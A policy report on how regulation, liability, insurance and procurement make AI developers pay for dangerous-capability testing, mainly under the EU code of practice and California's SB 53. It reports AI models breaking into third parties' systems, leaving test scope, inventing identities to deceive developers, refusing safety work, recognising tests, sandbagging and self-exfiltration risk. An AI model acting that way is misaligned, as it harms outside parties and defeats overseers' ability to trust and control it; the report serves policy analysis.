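# How Regulation, Liability, Insurance and Procurement Make AI Developers Pay for Dangerous-Capability Testing

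## What dangerous-capability testing is, and what it means for a risk to be priced

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help cause severe harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The companies that build the most capable models run such tests before release, and government institutes and specialist firms run others. The results influence who can use a model and what safeguards it has. Until about 2025, the companies decided whether to do any of this work. The European Union's AI Act (which developers can comply with by following a code of practice) and California's SB 53 now require parts of it, and lawsuits, insurers and government buyers also attach financial consequences to it. How much those consequences change what developers do depends first on what the work involves.

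### The work itself

A CBRN evaluation covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It measures "uplift", which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, defines as the extra ability to plan or carry out an attack that a non-expert gets from the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also assesses how much a model adds to what experts can do. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, mostly using a version without the usual safeguards. They scored that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could give). The biologists' median score was 2. The chemists disagreed, with two putting the model level with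 a knowledgeable specialist and another giving it 0.

Anthropic also ran automated tests, including a set of virology questions with images, on which the model scored 0.58 and human experts average 0.221. The company decided to treat the model as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and kept the corresponding protections in place. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

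High scores on test questions don't show whether a model could help a novice do the work in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real lab for eight weeks, half with AI models and the internet and half with the internet alone. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core steps, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. That difference is well within chance, though the AI group tended to get further before stalling. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks instead, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

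The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's, so its result offers little reassurance about current models. The gap between the two methods matters more here, because a rule that only requires a developer to assess CBRN risk lets it choose between an automated question set and a two-month laboratory trial. These differ greatly in cost and can give different results.

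Cyber evaluations are easier to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds "ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, a network with strong defences and no deliberate weak point for the model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, running with its cyber safeguards off, broke in every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 in model usage for a successful one. The range took five months to design, build and secure. Each attempt therefore costs little compared with building the range, and testers have to keep paying for new ranges because one that a model solves in every run cannot show whether the next model is better.

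A result like this matters to a developer when it crosses a threshold set in advance. Under OpenAI's policy, as described in August 2026, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and according to Constantin, AISI regards the Zero Energy results as support for it.

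A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops people using a model for harm, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or checking who holds the account. Anthropic's newest release combines several of these. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations must apply and pass vetting to use Mythos, which has looser ones.

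Developers can measure safeguards too. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model out of its refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But real users may get past safeguards more easily than testers expect. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses out of the models despite their safeguards. Tightening a safeguard also has a cost for as long as the model is on sale. Anthropic accepted that the filters on Fable 5.1, released in September, would block some harmless requests, leaving some paying customers without an answer.

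Tests for misaligned behaviour are different because they examine what a model tends to do unasked. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or methods its developer did not intend. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models play a research assistant inside an AI company and gave them safety work, such as generating training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers looked for deliberately bad work and found none in four models from 2025, although two of the four often refused the task openly.

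Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out little. A model might sabotage only when it is confident that it won't be caught, and some of the models recognised that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. If a model tries hard to break into a network and fails, that is fairly solid evidence that it lacks the ability. Good behaviour in a simulated office is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a real one, because it may have recognised the simulation.

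Bad behaviour in a simulation is more informative, and AISI has since found some. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a test in which the model only had to complete a cybersecurity exercise. The model went outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, and in some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers.

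### The voluntary period

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023 as company policy. These documents state which severe risks a developer tests for, what results trigger action and what action follows. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish such frameworks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

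Nobody could enforce the promise. Four large developers had made an earlier one at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, when they agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give AISI that access. Tech Monitor quoted Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the Seoul commitments, as saying that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

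The frameworks also gave the companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which the company defends thresholds written in words rather than numbers as offering "important flexibility". Wanting flexibility is reasonable while the science is young, but such thresholds also mean that the company that wrote the threshold, ran the test and interpreted the result would be the only party able to say that it had crossed the threshold.

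Practices from those years continued after the laws took effect. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 against both its own Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets California's law and the EU code. Much of the same testing serves both, so it is hard to say whether the company ran any given test because of the law or would have run it anyway.

### Why a developer left to itself tests too little

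Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Pollution is the textbook example. Severe AI harm is similar because, if someone uses a model to make a pathogen or shut down a hospital's computers, most of the victims will have no connection to the developer.

A company that counts only its own losses will pay for testing until another dollar of testing saves it less than a dollar. If it would bear a tenth of any harm, it stops when another dollar would still prevent ten dollars of harm, nine of them to other people. Society would be better off if the company continued until another dollar of testing prevented only a dollar of harm. The gap widens with the size of the disaster, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and so bears only a small share of a very large loss.

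Even testing can have this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real third parties during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The owners of those systems had no say in how carefully the tests were set up.

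Developers still have some private incentive to test. They want customers to trust their products, and a model that misbehaves inside the company is first a problem for the company itself. OpenAI will not let its own staff use a new model until the model has been through an alignment evaluation that can block that use. The claim is only that these incentives lead to less testing than outsiders would choose to pay for.

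Four channels can push the cost back onto the developer. The most direct is a statutory duty backed by a penalty, which can apply before any harm occurs, but a regulator must be able to detect breaches. Liability applies after harm occurs, when victims sue, and the prospect of paying them gives the developer a reason to take care now. For this to work, a victim must be able to trace the harm to the developer, and the developer must have enough money to pay.

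Insurance terms build on liability, because an insurer that will have to pay the judgment has reason to ask what testing the developer did, and to charge more or refuse cover if the answer is poor. But an ordinary policy that pays out whether or not the developer tested gives the developer less reason to test than it would have with no insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines whether insurance would make frontier developers more careful on balance, notes that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen up to then.

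The remaining channel is procurement. A government department or large company can refuse to sign a contract without a test report, even if no regulator requires one and no disaster has happened. But these conditions affect only developers who want the buyer's business, and the buyer will naturally ask about the harms that worry it as a customer.

### When a risk counts as priced

A risk is priced, in the sense used from here on, when neglecting it carries an expected private cost large enough to influence what a developer spends on it. Four questions help to decide whether that is so:

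1. Does a law, contract or insurance policy name the risk?
2. Does it require a specific test or safeguard?
3. Can someone outside the company check the work?
4. Does neglect cost the developer more than compliance?

The cost comparison determines whether a risk is priced, but it means little until the other questions are answered. Suppose a law names a risk but requires only that the developer describe its approach. The developer can comply by writing a few paragraphs. Omitting them may well cost more than writing them, but in that case the law has priced the description without giving the developer any more reason to test.

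Setting a specific threshold is hard, even for people acting in good faith. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the latest Claude release had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but he complained that nobody had made clear what higher number would have triggered it. The Amazon researchers draw a similar lesson from their own work on uplift and want evaluators to fix thresholds before seeing results. If a requirement to "evaluate" sets no threshold, a developer can meet it whatever the evaluation finds.

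The amount of outside checking varies. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, though outside evaluators tested some versions of the model. AISI built Zero Energy and ran the models through it itself. Souly and colleagues describe a further difficulty for outside checkers, which is that even an honest and competently run test for misalignment may miss the behaviour.

An example with invented numbers shows how a law can name a risk and still leave it unpriced. Suppose a statute requires a particular test for loss of control, which is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and gives a regulator the power to inspect. The test costs $4 million, including the cost of delaying the product. The fine for skipping it is $2 million, and the regulator catches one offender in ten, so the expected penalty is $200,000. A developer that considers only money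 would skip the test and save $3.8 million on average. It would skip the test even if it were certain to be caught, because the $2 million fine is less than the $4 million cost of testing. If the regulator still caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to make testing the cheaper choice.

The other channels also raise the expected cost of skipping the test. Suppose that skipping it also raises the chance of a $1 billion court judgment by one in a thousand, and that the company could pay the judgment. That adds $1 million, for a total of $1.2 million, which is still less than the $4 million the test costs. Now suppose that a government contract would bring $10 million in profit, and that there is an even chance the buyer will refuse to sign without a test report. That adds another $5 million. The expected cost of skipping the test is now $6.2 million, so the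 developer runs it.

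## What the EU code of practice requires developers to test and document

The EU's rules apply to each model separately. Suppose a developer commits on 1 March to training a new model that it plans to release in the EU on 1 September.

### How a model comes under the rules

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers are the companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market. Under *Article 51* (European Commission's consolidated text), the law presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

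The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do, but the developer knows it early because training takes a lot of planning and the computing is allocated in advance, according to *Recital 112* in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act. The developer in the example therefore knows on 1 March that its model will pass the threshold, and Article 52 gives it two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue in the same notification that this model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model after learning about it by other means.

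Many of the duties depend on when a provider places the model on the market, which can happen before the public launch. A company that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service may already have placed the model on the market. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission's 2024 Q&A, mentions an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover systemic-risk models. The Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for other people, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer would struggle to claim that an unreleased model is not on the market if the model already helps to run a service it sells, but would have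 a better case if it is still testing the model.

### What Article 55 leaves open

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on the same site.

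The article doesn't name any risks, tests or thresholds. A developer reading it alone would not know whether to test for help with weapons, how long to spend on it, or what result should stop a release. The code of practice supplies much of that detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. The chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and contains ten commitments.

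### The safety framework and the risks it must cover

A developer that has signed the code first needs a safety framework. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If the developer in the example notifies on 15 March, it has until 12 April. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

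The framework has to describe:

- the points during a model's life at which the developer will run quick, mostly automated evaluations, for example after a given amount of training
- how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards each level of risk would require
- when it expects to have a model that passes the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to release.

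Developers must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate or that they have stopped following it. The assessment must list any departures from the framework and the reasons for them.

The developer then identifies the risks that its model poses. Every signatory has to cover four:

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making a weapon much easier for a newcomer to build.
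- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Loss of control:** people no longer being able to direct or stop a model, for instance because of misalignment, deception or self-replication.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

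The developer must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes major accidents and concentration of power. It must write scenarios for how each risk it identifies could cause harm.

EU rules list loss of control on equal terms with weapons and cyberattacks, but the evaluation requirements don't fully settle what a developer must do about it.

### What counts as an adequate evaluation

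A developer can use the quick evaluations while training the model, but before release it must complete a full assessment of each risk. That means collecting outside information (such as research literature, past incidents and expert interviews), evaluating the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a description such as "moderate" instead of a number.

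The evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice. This standard rises as testing improves. For example, a developer would struggle to defend a simulated network as state of the art once every recent model had broken into it.

The chapter's examples include both cheap question sets and more expensive studies of how much a model helps human participants, so a developer assessing biological risk can still choose either. But it must ensure that the results have "external validity", meaning that they are a fair guide to how the model would behave outside the test. Given how differently novices performed in the laboratory trial and the computer-based study described earlier, a developer that relied on questions alone would find that choice harder to defend.

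A careless test can also make a model look weaker than it is. Developers therefore have to use the best available elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's abilities by, for example, giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. They must put in at least as much effort as the attackers in their own scenarios would, and test the model with tools like those it will have in use. They also have to minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly ("sandbagging"). The AISI case study showed that this is hard to rule out.

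Loss of control raises a further problem because it depends partly on a model's tendencies. The code lists misalignment and power-seeking among the "propensities" that can give rise to systemic risks, but its central evaluation duty is to assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances include the tools and access that a model has). Because of the "and/or", a developer could argue that it had met the duty by measuring whether its model was able to escape oversight, without measuring how often the model tried to. The AI Office could reply, also with some support from the text, that such a test was not appropriate to the risk.

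### Who does the testing

The appendix on evaluation teams requires each team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A biological evaluation, for example, needs people who understand biology as well as people who know how to test models. The code suggests that a PhD or comparable research experience, having designed a respected evaluation method, or three years of relevant work can indicate expertise, but none of these is a minimum requirement.

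The team also needs enough time to design, run, debug and analyse its tests. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. For a release on 1 September, that would mean starting by about 4 August, with a model close enough to final for the results to apply. A developer could defend a shorter period, but 20 days is the only figure the drafters gave.

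Evaluators need adequate access as well as time. Where appropriate, they should be able to see a model's written reasoning and internal workings, and to use the version with the fewest safeguards. Otherwise they may measure how well the model refuses requests, which reveals little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. The developer must also provide enough computing power, staff and engineering support, including help fixing software bugs that would make the model look less capable than it is.

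The developer must bring in independent outside evaluators as well as running its own tests. They must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management, and the developer must not control their conclusions. The definition doesn't expressly prevent the developer from paying them, so the AI Office may have to decide how much income from one client amounts to dependence. The evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and resources. Without the evaluators' permission, the developer cannot store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test and prepare for it.

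A developer can skip outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already gone through the full process, or that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. For each risk, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify. A flagship that a company advertises as its most capable yet should usually fail the benchmark condition, at least for cyber and CBRN risks.

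The other exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The code requires an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why the exception applied. This condition is the weaker of the two because few organisations have both the expertise and the security to test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, and the developer partly determines how attractive the job is.

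Outside scrutiny is supposed to continue after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

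### Deciding whether to release

Once it has the results, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must have defined measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the new model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case, for example, the tests understated the model's abilities or the safeguards fail.

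The code is stricter about thresholds than the voluntary frameworks were, but developers still write their own. Two companies could set very different limits for biological risk and both comply, as long as each limit was measurable and justified. Developers may supplement capabilities with measures of a model's tendencies but do not have to, so a developer could base its loss-of-control threshold entirely on capabilities.

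If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers continued development and use as well as sale, so a company that followed it literally would also have to stop using a dangerous model internally. No outsider has to approve the decision to proceed. If an evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous, the developer must report whether and how that influenced the decision, but the evaluator cannot veto the decision.

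### Safeguards and security

The code lets developers choose their safeguards. Its examples include filtering the training data and the refusal training, input filters and customer vetting described earlier. The chosen safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. If the case for release depends on a safeguard, the evaluation has to test that safeguard under attack, and the test must be more thorough the more the case depends on it.

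The code's security requirements address theft of the model, since a thief could remove the safeguards. Developers must state which attackers they intend to keep out, including at least outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, who already have attack infrastructure but no access to the company. The code does not explicitly require protection against the best-resourced state attackers, though it mentions "other expected threat actors".

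The code counts AI models themselves as possible insider threats. Developers have to guard against a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging work there, partly by running models in isolated environments. Most of the listed security measures are ordinary corporate ones, such as encryption, background checks and limits on who can access the model's parameters (the numbers that make it work). A developer can use different measures if they achieve the same aims. The security duties end when the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters are already public.

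### The model report

By the release date, the developer must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, the main document the Commission can use to check the developer's work. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks and describe how the developer ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office gets at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and can ask for more. The developer must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators.

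The samples are a sensible precaution, since a reader who sees only a score cannot tell whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because the software crashed. But five samples from a test with hundreds of runs could easily miss something rare, and what providers write alongside them may vary a good deal in quality.

The code lets a developer deliver the report on the day it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it has sent a shorter interim report without delay. The AI Office is therefore left to review most releases after they have happened, unless it has learned enough from earlier discussions to intervene. Developers must normally update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, and before releasing any deliberate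 change that undermines the case for safety. They need to publish a summary only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The code also requires the developer to assign responsibility for risk within the company. It distinguishes between overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it and giving assurance that the system works. It presumes that a company has met this requirement if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the Commission published in October, provides a legal analysis and a checklist. It concentrates on how companies define these roles because it finds that this area most needs clarification. The accompanying duty to provide resources may matter more for testing, since a risk officer without staff or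 computing time cannot check much.

### When something goes wrong

Signatories have to report serious incidents on deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
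| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyze the cause, covering the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

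Under the code, a developer may have to redo the assessment behind its model report if an incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model, undermines the reasons for releasing its own model.

### Why a voluntary code carries legal weight

No company has to sign the code, and breaking one of its commitments is not in itself an offence. Article 55 imposes the legal duty, and it lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that this code is adequate for that purpose. According to the Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. But according to the code itself, following it is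 not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.ai, although Zhipu.ai had signed the Seoul commitments.

A developer that doesn't sign the code must still comply with Article 55 if it provides a systemic-risk model in the EU. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act doesn't define what is adequate, so the developer has to make its case without knowing what the Commission will accept.

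In practice, the AI Office will probably judge non-signatories against the code too. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, has seen the office's approach at first hand. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), he writes that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Soon after the code was published, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter a "minimum standard of practice" that might influence expectations worldwide. A non-signatory could choose different tests but would probably have to explain why they were as good as the code's.

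### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the duties applied but the AI Office could not compel anyone to meet them. As Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, it could only engage with providers informally. That changed on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now use four main powers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance.
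- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. It can do this if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.
- Under Article 93, it can request safeguards, restrict sales of a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with turnover above €500 million.

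The Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently breaching the Act, or for refusing to cooperate. A company that supplies misleading information or denies access to its model can therefore be fined even if its testing was sound. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the code.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain documentation and other general duties, but it oddly leaves out Article 55, which contains the testing duties. The Commission can require a provider to add safeguards against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern. It can still fine a provider that neglected its testing, and it can restrict a model without relying on that part of the article. But ordering a provider to redo inadequate testing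 is less straightforward than the Commission's main powers suggest.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers began. Test networks like AISI's take months to build, so a unit of that size will have to borrow tests, hire outside experts or depend heavily on what companies send it. The Commission has since added a lead scientific adviser who specialises in the safety and verification of AI systems (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), and Forkast, a news site, has described a hiring surge at the AI Office.

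The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers. In its account of what would change on 2 August, the Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. This approach can get answers quickly from companies that want to cooperate, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence of what the office asked for or whether a company changed anything as a result.

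The Commission almost certainly sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Forkast gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported around 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week.

Sources differ on how many providers received safety requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients across safety and copyright together. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), drawing on Euractiv's report, says that figure covers the copyright requests and describes a separate, selective set on safety. Neither account supports reading the figure as 30 safety investigations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for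 technology, did not name the companies but said some had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

The safety questions follow the code closely. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. These questions help the Commission find out whether testing influences decisions, because a company that ignored its evaluators would have to admit it or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

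In September, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October, Virkkunen had confirmed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, links the requests to the break-ins and reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed match the August questions, so these may be some of the same letters. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins.

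As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model or issued a formal finding against one by early December 2026. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as questions to the companies. Before fining a provider, the Commission would still have to send it preliminary findings and hear its response. The provider could then ask the EU's Court of Justice to reduce or cancel the fine.

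## What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and keep to it. This is simpler than what the EU code requires, since a developer that follows the code has to convince a regulator that its tests were good enough.

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest an alternative, and SB 53 draws on their report. An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, adopted the experts' phrase "trust, but verify" in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

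### Which companies and models the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can exceed California's threshold by training an older model further.

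A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, and all of the penalties for breaking them, apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that spent investors' money on training such a model would have to publish a basic description of it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not need a safety framework, and the Attorney General could not seek a penalty under SB 53 if it ignored the duties it did have.

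These thresholds may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The legislature would have to amend the law to make any changes.

### Which risks count

SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

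- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's wording on cyberattacks is narrow. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, a human is supervising the model, so the attack arguably falls outside the definition however much damage it does. AISI's tests on simulated networks fit the definition well because they measure whether a model can break in by itself. But SB 53 gives developers little reason to study how much a model helps human hackers, which the EU code covers under its broader category of cyber offence.

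The definition also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer could rely on that exclusion if its model only repeated what is in textbooks. The definition does not mention large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks named in the EU code.

The definition includes loss of control, but only where it could foreseeably lead to harm on the scale the law describes. A misaligned model that did moderate damage to hundreds of companies, one at a time, might never meet it because no single incident would be large enough.

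### The published plan

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, several of which bear directly on testing:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them
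- the safeguards it applies when an assessment calls for them
- how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
- how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The other subjects include protecting unreleased models from theft, responding to incidents, and using national and international standards.

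The legislature's central design choice in SB 53 was to make the plan binding but leave most of its content to the developer. The law does not name any test, set a score that should stop a release, or specify how long an evaluation should last. Even on outside evaluators, it requires the developer only to describe its approach to using them.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no waiting period before the company can rely on the change, so the company could apparently relax a threshold, release a model under the relaxed threshold and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

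### Reports on new models and internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card, the document that developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report if it contains this information.

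Summaries are easier to write than the model report the EU code requires, but harder to check because California officials do not automatically receive full results or samples of the model's answers. The company can also redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, as long as it explains the redaction and keeps the original for five years.

Internal use of a model does not trigger the transparency report, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Instead, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law.

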